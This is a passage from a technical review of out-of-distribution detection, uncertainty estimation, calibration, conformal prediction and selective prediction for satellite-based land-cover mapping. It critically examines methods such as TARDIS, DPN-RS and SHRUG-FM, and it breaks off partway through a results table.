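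*RS-OOD* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on RemoteCLIP, a vision-language model pretrained on overhead images. The method learns two sets of prompts, which are adjustable vectors that take the place of words. One set describes the familiar scenes in general and the other describes each class. RS-OOD treats a part of an image as familiar if it matches both. It then adds its most confident predictions on unlabelled images to the training data. The main experiments used only 4 labelled images for each of 15 classes.

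The average AUROC over five datasets rose from 0.54 for RemoteCLIP alone, which is near chance, to 0.65. This is a clear improvement, but the detector is still weak. On NWPU-RESISC45 the AUROC was 0.66, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images had "virtually no overlap" there. Without overlap, the AUROC would be close to 1. Some of the confusion may come from the test, because Ji and colleagues mention that the familiar and unfamiliar sets shared some categories.

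### Learning from the deployment area

A mapmaker usually has plenty of images of the new region and lacks only the labels. TARDIS (Test-time Addressing of Distribution Shifts at Scale), the detector that Ekim and colleagues developed, uses those images in four steps:

1. Collect a sample of training images and a sample of unlabelled images from the deployment area. The unlabelled sample may contain familiar and unfamiliar images.
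2. Run both samples through the trained network without changing it. Record the activations of one layer and keep only the highest value in each channel (one of the layer's feature maps), so that each image becomes a single vector.
3. Sort all the vectors into k clusters with k-means, which groups each vector with the nearest cluster centre and moves the centres until the groups settle. If training images make up less than a share T of a cluster, label the whole cluster "surrogate OOD". Otherwise, label it "surrogate ID".
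4. Train a logistic classifier to predict these stand-in labels from the vectors.

For a new image with the vector z, the classifier outputs a probability that the image is unfamiliar:

$$g(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}$$

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. A user can map the probability directly or flag every image above 0.5.

To choose k and T without any examples of unfamiliar images, Ekim and colleagues minimise

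$$H+P_{\text{mis}}-P_{\text{corr}}$$

H is the average entropy of the clusters, which is low when most clusters contain only one kind of image. P_mis is the share of training images that end up in clusters labelled OOD, and P_corr is the share that end up in clusters labelled ID. After experimenting, they fixed k at 30% of the number of samples and T at 0.1.

With so many clusters, each contains only three or four images on average. In a cluster of ten or fewer, a single training image is enough to reach the 10% threshold. Step 3 therefore does nearly the same thing as a nearest-neighbour detector, which checks whether an unlabelled image has a training image among its nearest neighbours. The logistic classifier then replaces these small clusters with one smooth boundary.

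Ekim and colleagues report that the classifier is essential. When rivers were the unfamiliar class, removing it cut the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.79. The size of that benefit is uncertain, because the complete method's AUROC on rivers is only 0.81 in their main results.

### The 17 tests

Eleven of the tests use EuroSAT, a collection of 27,000 small Sentinel-2 images from Europe in ten land-cover and land-use classes. In the geographic test, Ekim and colleagues split the images at the middle longitude, trained a network on western Europe and treated eastern Europe as unfamiliar. In the other ten, they trained on nine classes and withheld the tenth. The table compares TARDIS with the same classifier trained on the true ID and OOD labels, which should set an upper limit on TARDIS's performance.

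| Unfamiliar images | AUROC of TARDIS | AUROC with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Sea and lakes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Forest | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Industrial areas | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pasture | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Annual crops | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Permanent crops | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Herbaceous vegetation | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Residential areas | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Rivers | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Highways | 0.56 | 0.63 |

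The other six tests use a network that maps buildings in xBD, a set of very detailed images of disaster areas. The unfamiliar images came from a different place, disaster or date, and the AUROC ranged from 0.93 to 1.00. Two of these tests use the same two Californian wildfires with their roles swapped and have identical results in every column, so there may be only 16 distinct tests in total.

In 13 of the 17 cases, the AUROC with clustering did not differ significantly from the AUROC with true labels, so clustering seems to reduce performance only slightly. For highways, even true labels gave an AUROC of only 0.63, so clustering was not the main obstacle. A highway is a thin strip in an image otherwise full of fields and houses, all of which also appear in the network's training images of other classes. The same probably applies to rivers.

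For a regional map, the most useful result is the AUROC of 0.89 between western and eastern Europe, which is respectable for neighbouring regions imaged by the same satellites. But the tests were easier than real use because all the unlabelled images were unfamiliar, so TARDIS only had to separate one collection from another. A real deployment area mixes familiar and unfamiliar land. Ekim and colleagues also write that they both trained and evaluated the classifier on the surrogate labels. If so, the AUROC partly measures agreement with the method's own clusters.

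High detector scores are also a poor guide to whether the map is wrong. In one xBD test, a network was trained on images of Hurricane Matthew. A detector separated these almost perfectly from images of a Mexican earthquake, yet the network was 77% accurate on the earthquake images. A mask based on the detector would have removed nearly all of the earthquake map, including the correct parts.

### The choice of layer

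The results depend heavily on which layer the activations come from. In their supplement, Ekim and colleagues use true labels to compare ten layers by FPR95. For highways, FPR95 ranged from 0.83 at the first convolutional layer to 0.08 at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. For eastern Europe, it was 0.32 at the first layer, 0.09 about a quarter of the way through, and 0.77 at the last.

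Late layers probably do badly on eastern Europe because training rewards the network for ignoring regional differences. The network should label both western and eastern pastures "pasture", so their activations become more alike towards the output. A middle layer may work better than the final embedding for detecting that a region looks different, though the best layer for detecting a new class may be another one.

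Ekim and colleagues say they chose the best layer for each test. That choice requires examples already labelled as unfamiliar, which a mapmaker in a new region doesn't have.

### Does TARDIS beat the simpler scores?

Ekim and colleagues also compare TARDIS's average AUROC with those of five other detectors. The bottom row of the table adds the average of the individual TARDIS results given above.

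| Detector | Covariate shift (7 tests) | New class (10 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| MSP | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| ReAct | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| NAP | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| TARDIS, as reported in the comparison | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TARDIS, average of the individual tests | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The two rows for TARDIS should agree because they cover the same tests. The figures in the comparison exceed the averages with true labels (0.96 and 0.91), which were supposed to be the upper limit. Ekim and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

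The individual results may come from an early layer and the comparison from better ones, which could explain the discrepancy, but this is a guess. With true labels, the individual tests gave an FPR95 of 0.78 for highways and 0.32 for eastern Europe. These values are close to the first convolutional layer's 0.83 and 0.32, and far from the best layers' 0.08 and 0.09.

TARDIS's rank depends on which averages are used. With the averages of the individual tests, it would tie with NAP under covariate shift and come fifth of six on new classes, behind plain MSP. It is safer to conclude that TARDIS performs about as well as the others. Ekim and colleagues, who designed it to be practical rather than to set a record, claim the same in their abstract.

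MSP does better here than its weakness on the oil palm example would suggest. Xiang and colleagues also found that it outperformed most detectors that require extra training. Mapmakers can compute MSP with no extra effort, so it makes sense to adopt a more complicated detector only if it beats MSP on local data.

### Screening the world for a field-boundary model

Ekim and colleagues then applied TARDIS to a model, trained on *Fields of The World*, that outlines farm fields from two Sentinel-2 images, one from the planting season and one from the harvest. They sampled 500 training images and 1,200 unlabelled ones from random land locations around the world, all with little cloud. Because no one knew which images were unfamiliar, they couldn't test the layers, so they took one from the middle of the network.

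TARDIS most often flagged deserts, such as the Sahara and the interior of Australia, and polar areas, such as Iceland's glaciers. This makes sense because the training images mostly show moderately moist farmland. But glaciers have no fields to map, and an ordinary land-cover map would exclude such places just as well. The detector would be more useful if it could pick out farmland where the model fails, and the world map doesn't show whether it can.

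The sampling could affect which farmland is flagged as unfamiliar. Ekim and colleagues describe taking 50 training images per country, so 500 images would cover only ten of the dataset's two dozen countries and regions. Land typical of a missing country could count as unfamiliar even though the model had trained on it. Ekim and colleagues also used fixed planting and harvest dates for each hemisphere, so images from parts of the tropics with a different growing calendar may look unfamiliar because of their season.

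Each image covers a square 2.56 km wide and gets a single score, even though one square can contain both irrigated fields and desert. A mask made from these scores is therefore much coarser than an area of applicability computed pixel by pixel.

### How long would Africa take?

According to Ekim and colleagues, TARDIS could screen mainland Africa in under four hours on a single graphics processor. Africa's 29.77 million km² contain about 4.5 million squares of 6.55 km², which would take 3.8 hours at 0.003 seconds each.

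The 0.003 seconds, which the supplement lists as the classifier's prediction time, cover only running the logistic classifier on activations that have already been extracted. To get the activations, a user must first download both images for every square and run them through the network up to the chosen layer, at the start of the model's second half. This is a large part of the work of making the map itself. Ekim and colleagues give a very different estimate in another version of the paper, about 15 days on a single ordinary processor, based on the same 0.003 seconds.

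If a mapmaker is going to run the model over all of Africa anyway, TARDIS adds almost no computation, because it uses activations the model already produces. But using TARDIS to decide in advance where the model is worth running takes much more computation, because the model has to be run to produce those activations.

### Do the flags track errors?

The only evidence linking TARDIS's scores to field-boundary errors is a comparison between countries. Ekim and colleagues plotted the model's F1 score on each country's test images against the skewness of the detector's scores there. Skewness is high when nearly all of a country's images get a low probability of being unfamiliar and a few get a high one, and lower when the scores are more mixed. Portugal, Cambodia and Vietnam had low skewness, and the model mapped their field boundaries poorly.

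Skewness was only weakly related to F1, explaining 16% of its variation between countries (R² = 0.16, a correlation of about 0.4). With the 21 countries and regions in the plot, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about 7% of the time. Small fields or frequent cloud could also produce the correlation by both lowering F1 and spreading out the detector's scores, even if unfamiliarity did not cause the errors.

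All these countries also supplied training data, so the comparison doesn't show what happens in a country outside that data. A mask also has to pick out the images within a country that have the wrong boundaries. The comparison uses one value per country, so it can't show whether those are the images being flagged.

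## Do uncertainty estimates rise outside the training region?

An uncertainty estimate describes how far off a prediction may be, so it seems a more direct guide to errors than an out-of-distribution detector, which measures how unusual an input is. But an uncertainty estimate can support a mask only if it rises outside the training region, and several common estimates often don't rise there.

### Noisy data and missing knowledge

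A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. A pixel that is half forest and half maize has no single right label, and more training examples wouldn't change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as when the training data contain no plantations, and labels from the right places would reduce it. The boundary between the two depends on the predictors. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty relative to the current features. For example, two crops that look the same in optical images may become easy to separate once a mapmaker adds radar.

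A new region should mainly raise epistemic uncertainty. Researchers often estimate this by training a group of models, called an ensemble, for the same task and measuring how much their predictions differ. A deep ensemble consists of neural networks that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

For a numerical target such as biomass, each model m predicts a value μ_m and a variance σ_m². *Overcoming "Physics Shock" in Earth Observation* (2026), which maps floods, splits the total variance of M models into two parts:

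$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If two models predict 100 and 140 tonnes per hectare, each with a standard deviation of 15, the aleatoric variance is 225 and the epistemic variance is 400. The total variance is 625, which gives a standard deviation of 25.

For classes, the usual measure is entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely:

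$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

The entropy of the averaged prediction splits in the same way:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The mutual information, I, is the total entropy minus the models' average entropy. The table shows this calculation for two models that choose between forest and maize.

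| Model 1 (forest : maize) | Model 2 (forest : maize) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 50 : 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 95 : 5 | 5 : 95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 95 : 5 | 95 : 5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average prediction, 50:50, and the same total entropy. All of that uncertainty counts as noise in the data when both models are undecided, but most of it counts as missing knowledge (the epistemic part) when each model is confident of a different class. In the last row, the models agree and are confident, so the epistemic part is zero whether they are right or wrong.

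### How an ensemble can agree and be wrong

Members of an ensemble share their training data, predictors and usually their design, so they tend to miss the same things. In experiments on several tasks, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* found that deep ensembles capture the uncertainty due to randomness in training, which was larger than the uncertainty due to the particular sample of training data. This helps explain why ensembles work well on data similar to their training data. But neither kind of uncertainty accounts for something missing from every sample from the region. For example, if no oil palm grows there, labelling another thousand fields would not add any to the training data.

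In the invented oil palm example, two models can disagree less on the plantation, which both misclassify as forest, than on natural forest. The original model was 90% confident in "forest" for natural forest and 96% for the plantation. Suppose a second model, trained on the same data with a different random seed, has scores of 4g − c for forest, 4c for maize and 1 for pasture. Its confidence in "forest" is 80% for natural forest and 90% for the plantation. The gap between the models therefore shrinks from 10 percentage points on natural forest to 6 on the plantation.

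Disagreement can still be informative under other shifts. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used deep ensembles to predict El Niño in climate simulations. As climate change shifted sea temperatures, ocean heat and winds, disagreement was a reliable sign of growing errors, while aleatoric uncertainty estimates became less reliable. This may be a favourable case, because the same physical variables moved to new values and the ensemble members could extrapolate in different directions. Oil palm lies close to natural forest in the two features, so the members cannot diverge much.

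The evidence from satellite maps is less encouraging, even when the region doesn't change. Rey, Mnih and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation*, tested five-member ensembles and several other methods on French crops and on forest types worldwide. They flagged every pixel whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold and compared the flags with the errors. Common methods had limited success at finding misclassified pixels but were much better at finding badly mapped image tiles, each 1.28 km wide. An uncertainty layer may therefore be more useful for withholding whole tiles than single pixels.

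Rey and colleagues did not try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because earlier work had found this difficult in practice. Their unfamiliar inputs were patches of artificial noise, so the results don't show whether uncertainty rises on images from another continent. They also found that performance varied with the network and dataset, and recommended setting aside labelled data to test uncertainty, which a mapmaker can't do in a region without labels.

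### The spread of a random forest

A random forest is already an ensemble, so many mapmakers use the spread of its trees' predictions as an uncertainty layer. That spread stops changing outside the range of the training data, because each tree's prediction stays constant there. In the earlier biomass example, if the trees' predictions range from 180 to 220 tonnes per hectare at 1,500 mm of rain, they have the same range at 4,000 mm.

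In Meyer and Pebesma's single-predictor example, the prediction interval came from quantiles of the individual trees' predictions. It stayed the same width beyond the training data, even as the true curve moved away from the prediction. The interval of a linear regression did widen with distance from the centre of the data, because a small error in the slope has a larger effect farther out. But that interval is valid only if the relationship really is a straight line. Quantile regression forests, which estimate the whole distribution of the target, also fail to account for unfamiliar conditions.

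On Meyer and Pebesma's simulated map of Europe, too, the spread of the trees' predictions did not match the pattern of true errors. The dissimilarity index followed that pattern more closely, but it is unclear how much more closely, because they judged the tree spread by comparing maps and reported a correlation only for the index.

Tree spread is still useful inside the training domain because it shows where predictions are sensitive to small changes in the data, which may include places with few training points. Meyer and Pebesma therefore recommend publishing the applicability mask alongside the usual uncertainty estimates.

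### Training on unfamiliar images

Another approach is to include unfamiliar images in the training data and teach the network to be uncertain about them. Dirichlet prior networks do this. An ordinary classifier outputs one set of class probabilities, while these networks output a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of probabilities is. Its parameters come from the class scores s₁ to s_K:

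$$\alpha_k=e^{s_k},\qquad \alpha_0=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}$$

The probabilities p_k are the usual softmax output. The sum α₀, called the precision, is the information that the softmax discards, and its logarithm is the energy score described earlier. For example, with three classes, parameters of 20, 20 and 20 give each class a probability of one third, and so do parameters of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The precision is 60 in the first case, which should mean the image is familiar but ambiguous, and 0.3 in the second, which should mean it is unfamiliar.

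Nandy, Hsu and Lee, in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, found that early Dirichlet prior networks often produced much the same output for familiar images with several plausible classes as for unfamiliar images. They changed the training loss to make these outputs differ more. Gawlikowski, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *An Advanced Dirichlet Prior Network for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing*, adapted this loss to satellite and aerial images, where many classes look alike, and called the result DPN-RS.

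Half of each training batch consists of familiar images with labels, and half of unfamiliar ones. Let r be the average of the class scores after a sigmoid function has squeezed each into the range from 0 to 1. With the settings that Gawlikowski and colleagues chose, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{familiar}}=-\log p_y-\tfrac12\,r$$

$$L_{\text{unfamiliar}}=-\frac1K\sum_{k}\log p_k+\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac1K\right)r$$

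where y is the correct class. For familiar images, training raises the probability of the correct class and rewards high scores, which raise the precision. For unfamiliar images, it makes the classes equally likely and penalises high scores. The unfamiliar images need no class labels, so a mapmaker can collect them cheaply, but someone still has to choose them. Gawlikowski and colleagues argue that they need not resemble what the model will meet later. In their example, a European model that trains with African images as unfamiliar can then handle images from Asia.

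The results suggest that the choice of unfamiliar training images matters. The experiments used So2Sat LCZ42, a collection of small Sentinel-2 images from 42 places around the world, labelled with 17 classes such as compact high-rise, dense trees and water. With urban classes as the familiar data and vegetation as the unfamiliar training images, using the model's precision to detect water gave an AUROC of 0.99. When water and vegetation swapped roles, the AUROC was 0.88. An evidential neural network, a related model that trains without unfamiliar images, scored 0.73 on water and 0.55 on vegetation.

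The detector also performs worse when the geography changes. Gawlikowski and colleagues (2021) trained a similar network, treating urban and vegetation classes as familiar and rock and pavement as unfamiliar. It detected water with an AUROC of 0.96 in regions represented in training and 0.87 elsewhere.

For the 2022 paper, Gawlikowski and colleagues divided the cities into three groups: Europe and North America (plus Melbourne); China and Japan; and South America, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia ("South" in the table). One group supplied the familiar images, another supplied the unfamiliar images used in training, and the third was used for testing. Each cell in the table gives the result for DPN-RS first, then the result for the evidential network.

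| Familiar | Unfamiliar in training | New region | AUROC | Accuracy in new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North America | China and Japan | South | 0.85 / 0.68 | 45% / 54% |
| Europe and North America | South | China and Japan | 0.86 / 0.70 | 39% / 48% |
| China and Japan | Europe and North America | South | 0.95 / 0.66 | 26% / 50% |
| China and Japan | South | Europe and North America | 0.81 / 0.64 | 35% / 46% |
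| South | Europe and North America | China and Japan | 0.97 / 0.69 | 30% / 45% |
| South | China and Japan | Europe and North America | 0.91 / 0.70 | 32% / 42% |

DPN-RS recognised the new region fairly well in every case. Gawlikowski and colleagues attribute its weakest result, 0.81, to the variety of the southern cities, which made them less useful for teaching the network where the familiar data end. The network's highest class probability worked almost as well as its precision (0.82–0.95 against 0.81–0.97), so most of the benefit seems to come from training on unfamiliar images rather than from the Dirichlet distribution.

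The last column shows a possible drawback of DPN-RS, which was 92–96% accurate on familiar regions but only 26–45% accurate on new ones. The evidential network did better on the new regions every time. A likely reason is that the DPN-RS loss treats a foreign image as if it had no correct class, even when it shows a familiar one, such as dense trees in Tokyo. Training the detector this way may therefore have caused some of the errors it catches. This explanation is uncertain, because an older Dirichlet network that was also trained on unfamiliar images was 37–54% accurate in the new regions.

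### Calibration under stress

Detection scores depend only on how a model ranks images, but someone who reads "80% forest" on a map also needs the number itself to be right, which is a question of calibration. In August 2026, Lehmann and colleagues tested how well models stay calibrated under difficult conditions. They used 16 frozen encoders, which are networks that turn images into embeddings. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. They tested these on four classification datasets and five segmentation datasets, in which the model labels every pixel.

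They measured expected calibration error (ECE) by sorting predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{15}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total number of predictions. If 60 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other 40 fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.3, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18.

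The two stresses in the study were artificial damage to the test images (cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity) and a reduction in the amount of training data, down to 1%. The results show how confidence responds when images get worse or labels become scarce, which can also happen in a new region, but they don't measure the effect of the region itself.

On clean images, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and encoders pretrained on photographs were both accurate and well calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.04. Medium cloud (level 3 of 5) cut the average accuracy of the 16 encoders from 0.84 to 0.34, and the heaviest cloud cut it to 0.15. Confidence fell much less, so almost every model became overconfident. Under medium cloud, the average ECE was 0.40 for the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.24 for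 those pretrained on photographs.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders' embeddings change too little when the image changes. On damaged images, these encoders averaged about 0.82 and the photographic ones 0.61, on a scale where 1 means the arrangement of the embeddings is unchanged. The final layer then receives nearly the same input and returns nearly the same confidence. If a change of region has a similar effect, the stability that helps a foundation model generalise could also keep its confidence high on unfamiliar land. The evidence is only a correlation, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable embeddings but was the least overconfident of all.

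The study also tried three remedies on the classification datasets:

- **Temperature scaling** divides all the class scores by a constant fitted to held-out clean images. Under medium cloud, it left the satellite encoders' ECE essentially unchanged (0.400 before and 0.403 after), because clean images contain no information about the damage.
- **Deep ensembles** helped somewhat under medium cloud, but not consistently. For Prithvi, an ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 under medium cloud and raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest.
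- **A Gaussian-process layer**, which replaces the final layer with a distribution over many possible functions, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud. On clean images, it tripled the ECE from about 0.036 to 0.108.

The ensemble result is a weak test of ensembles in general. All five members were linear layers on the same frozen encoder, so none could use a difference between inputs that was lost in the embedding. Fitting a linear layer also has essentially one best solution, so the members' predictions had little room to differ. An ensemble of separately trained encoders might do better, but it would take much more compute.

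When Lehmann and colleagues cut the training data from 75% to 1%, the ranking of encoders by accuracy stayed fairly similar (a rank correlation of 0.75), but the ranking by calibration changed greatly (0.28). Calibration was also worst with little data. A mapmaker with a few hundred local labels therefore can't assume that the encoder that was best calibrated on a benchmark will also be best calibrated on the local task.

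### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes any model, however badly calibrated, and replaces its single answer with a set of labels. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct label. For a target of 90%, the basic method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier, and set aside 99 labelled calibration points that played no part in training.
2. Give each calibration point a score that is high when the model does badly, such as one minus the probability of the correct class.
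3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold q.
4. For a new pixel, include every class whose score would be at most q.

With n calibration points and an allowed error rate of a, the rule is to take the score with rank

$$\left\lceil (n+1)(1-a)\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 points and an error rate of 10%, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If q is 0.7, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3, so a pixel with 55% maize, 35% pasture and 10% forest gets the set {maize, pasture}.

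The guarantee follows from ranking the 100 scores, including the new pixel's. If the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and the set then contains the correct label. This requires the 100 points to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Random draws from the same population are exchangeable. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets are larger.

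The 90% coverage is an average, so it could be 95% on common crops and 60% on rare ones. Clustered labels can also violate the assumption within a single region. If the calibration pixels come from the same fields as the training pixels, their scores will be lower than those of pixels in unsampled fields, and q will be too low.

### Why the guarantee fails in a new region

Pixels from a new region are not exchangeable with the calibration points. Suppose the home region is 80% plains, where the prediction sets miss the correct label 5% of the time, and 20% hills, where they miss it 30% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, which matches the target. In a new region with 20% plains and 80% hills, the same threshold gives an error rate of 25%, so coverage falls from 90% to 75% even though the model performs the same on each kind of land.

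This case is covariate shift, which a mapmaker can correct by weighting the calibration scores. Hills are four times as common in the new region and plains a quarter as common, so each hill score gets a weight of 4 and each plains score gets a weight of 0.25. Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026) point out in *Multi-source conformal prediction* that weighting restores the exact guarantee only when the true ratios are known. These ratios are difficult to estimate with many predictors or a long embedding.

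Weighting does not help if the new region has conditions that the calibration data lack. It also fails under concept shift, because the calibration scores then reflect the wrong relation between images and labels. New-class shift is worse still, because no prediction set can be right for a class missing from the list. For oil palm, the set might be {forest} or include every listed class, and both would be wrong.

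### Several source regions

Hore and colleagues published a method in September 2026 that combines labelled data from several regions, or sources. It assumes that the regions differ only by covariate shift. For a new image, it works in four steps:

1. Add a small random shift to the image's feature vector.
2. For each source, measure how densely its training points surround the shifted vector, and choose the source with the highest density.
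3. Weight that source's calibration scores by how close each point is to the shifted vector. Give the new image a weight too, attached to an infinitely high score.
4. Find the 90% quantile of the weighted scores and include every label that scores no higher.

The infinite score makes the sets grow where data are scarce. In the simplest version, every calibration point within a fixed radius of the shifted vector has the same weight as the new image, and points outside it have none. With four calibration points in range, those points and the new image each have a weight of 20%. The four finite scores account for only 80%, so the 90% quantile is infinite and the set includes every label. This happens whenever fewer than nine calibration points are in range. The size of the set then reflects how much data supports a prediction, much as the local point density does. Hore and colleagues used a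 smoother version in their experiments to avoid unnecessarily large sets, so the cut-off there is less sharp.

One test of the method used Functional Map of the World, a collection of satellite images from 249 countries and regions in 62 classes. The images were grouped into five sources, Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. A shared network was trained on 40% of the images from each source, and the rest were divided into training, calibration and test images. Over 50 repetitions, the prediction sets included the correct label 88.6% of the time on average, against a target of 90%, and the median set contained about seven labels. This coverage was near or above the target in Africa, the Americas and Oceania but lower in Asia and Europe, even though the sets there were larger.

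The test images came from the same five continents as the training and calibration images, so this experiment doesn't show what happens on an unseen continent. Basic conformal prediction would also guarantee 90% average coverage here if its calibration images were a random sample from the same pool. The new method improves on it by adapting the prediction sets to local conditions and letting each source keep its training data private.

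A simulation in the same paper, with ten artificial sources and five predictors, did move the test data away from the sources, and coverage stayed close to 90%. But the target followed the same formula everywhere, which satisfies the method's main assumption. Land use may not satisfy it, because it is prone to concept shift. A more relevant test would leave one continent out of both training and calibration, then measure coverage there.

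## How are unreliable predictions withheld from a map?

A dissimilarity index, a detector's score and an ensemble's disagreement each attach a number to a pixel or tile. To turn that number into a mask, someone has to pick a cut-off and decide what happens beyond it. Machine-learning researchers call this selective prediction. The model f still computes an answer for every input x, and a selection rule g determines whether the map shows it:

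$$h(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x)=1\\ \text{no prediction} & \text{if } g(x)=0\end{cases}$$

The retained share is the fraction of predictions that the rule keeps, which papers usually call coverage. The risk is the failure rate among those predictions:

$$\text{retained share}=\mathbb{E}[g(x)]\qquad\qquad \text{risk}=\mathbb{E}[\text{fail}(x)\mid g(x)=1]$$

Here fail(x) is 1 if the prediction fails and 0 otherwise. For a single pixel, a prediction fails if the label is wrong. For a tile with thousands of pixels, someone has to decide how many wrong labels count as a failure.

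### A ten-tile example

Suppose a model maps ten tiles with uncertainty scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80. Its predictions for the fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth tiles are badly wrong.

| Withhold tiles scoring above | Tiles kept | Retained share | Failed tiles kept | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 10 | 100% | 4 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 8 | 80% | 2 | 0.25 |
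| 0.30 | 6 | 60% | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.18 | 4 | 40% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.13 | 3 | 30% | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.30 reduces both the risk and the retained share. Lowering it further to 0.18 brings the risk back up, because the fourth tile is wrong despite its low score. That tile can't be removed without also removing half of the correct ones.

A risk curve plots the risk against the retained share for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve is its average height, and it summarises how well the score ranks failures. Averaging the risks from keeping one tile, two tiles, and so on up to all ten gives 0.19. A random ranking would average 0.40. A perfect ranking, with the four failures last, would still average 0.11, because keeping more than six tiles means keeping some failures.

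How many tiles to keep depends on what errors and gaps cost, so a mapmaker can't determine it from the area. If acting on a wrong tile costs €100 and having an analyst check a withheld tile costs €40, keeping all ten tiles costs €400, keeping eight costs €280 and keeping six costs €260, the minimum. If a check costs €20, keeping three is cheapest.

All of this requires labels. A mapmaker working in a region without any has to use the risk curve from the home region, and the same cut-off may leave more failures on the new map.

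### SHRUG-FM

*SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a rule for selecting which of a geospatial foundation model's predictions to keep, based on the location, the embedding and the model's uncertainty. The researchers tested the rule on a network pretrained on SSL4EO-S12, a collection of Sentinel images from 250,000 locations worldwide. They added a further network on top to map burn scars, floods and landslides.

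It describes the site with 21 geophysical features, such as elevation, slope, snow cover and irrigated area. It converts each value to its percentile among the pretraining locations, so a site higher than 99% of them gets 0.99 for elevation. It also estimates how densely the pretraining locations surround the site.

For the embedding, comparing each image with every pretraining image would mean storing all their embeddings. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues instead group them into 64 clusters and keep only the cluster centres. If c is the nearest cluster, μ_c its centre and d̄_c the average distance of its own members from that centre, the normalised distance of an embedding e is

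$$d_c=\frac{\lVert e-\mu_c\rVert}{\bar d_c}$$

A second score, the nearest centroid distance deficit (NCDD), compares the nearest centre with the other k − 1:

$$\text{NCDD}=\sum_{j\neq c} d_j-(k-1)\,d_c$$

With three clusters at normalised distances of 1, 4 and 5, the NCDD is 4 + 5 − 2 × 1 = 7. At distances of 3, 4 and 5, it is 3. The lower value means that the image belongs to no cluster in particular, so it counts as unfamiliar. But an image at distances of 101, 104 and 105 also has an NCDD of 7, so the NCDD can miss an image that is far from every cluster, which the normalised distance would detect.

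The place and embedding signals measure distance from the pretraining images, whereas the AOA measures distance from the labelled training points. For a burn-scar model with only American labels, Australian woodland could therefore appear familiar on the place and embedding signals because the model's encoder had processed similar images during pretraining.

The rule measures uncertainty using an ensemble's average entropy (noise) and mutual information (disagreement), both described in the previous section. It averages each over the pixels where the ensemble predicts a burn scar, flood or landslide.

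A decision tree of depth three combines the signals, so each image goes through at most three yes-or-no tests before the tree accepts or withholds it. One burn-scar tree withholds any image whose NCDD is below a threshold. Above that threshold, it withholds images with high mutual information. An analyst can therefore see why the map has a gap, which would be harder with a large neural network.

A tree this shallow has at most eight end points, so it can assign at most eight different scores. A mapmaker who wants to keep exactly 75% of the images may have to choose at random among images with the same score. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues averaged over 100 random orderings to draw their curves.

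### Does combining the signals help?

The tree learns from labelled failures. An image counted as a failure if its F1 score was below 0.6 for burn scars and floods, or below 0.5 for landslides because they are harder to map. In each row, the table compares SHRUG-FM with whichever of four single signals performed best (average entropy, mutual information, normalised distance or NCDD).

| | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
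|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 263 | 1,936 | 68 |
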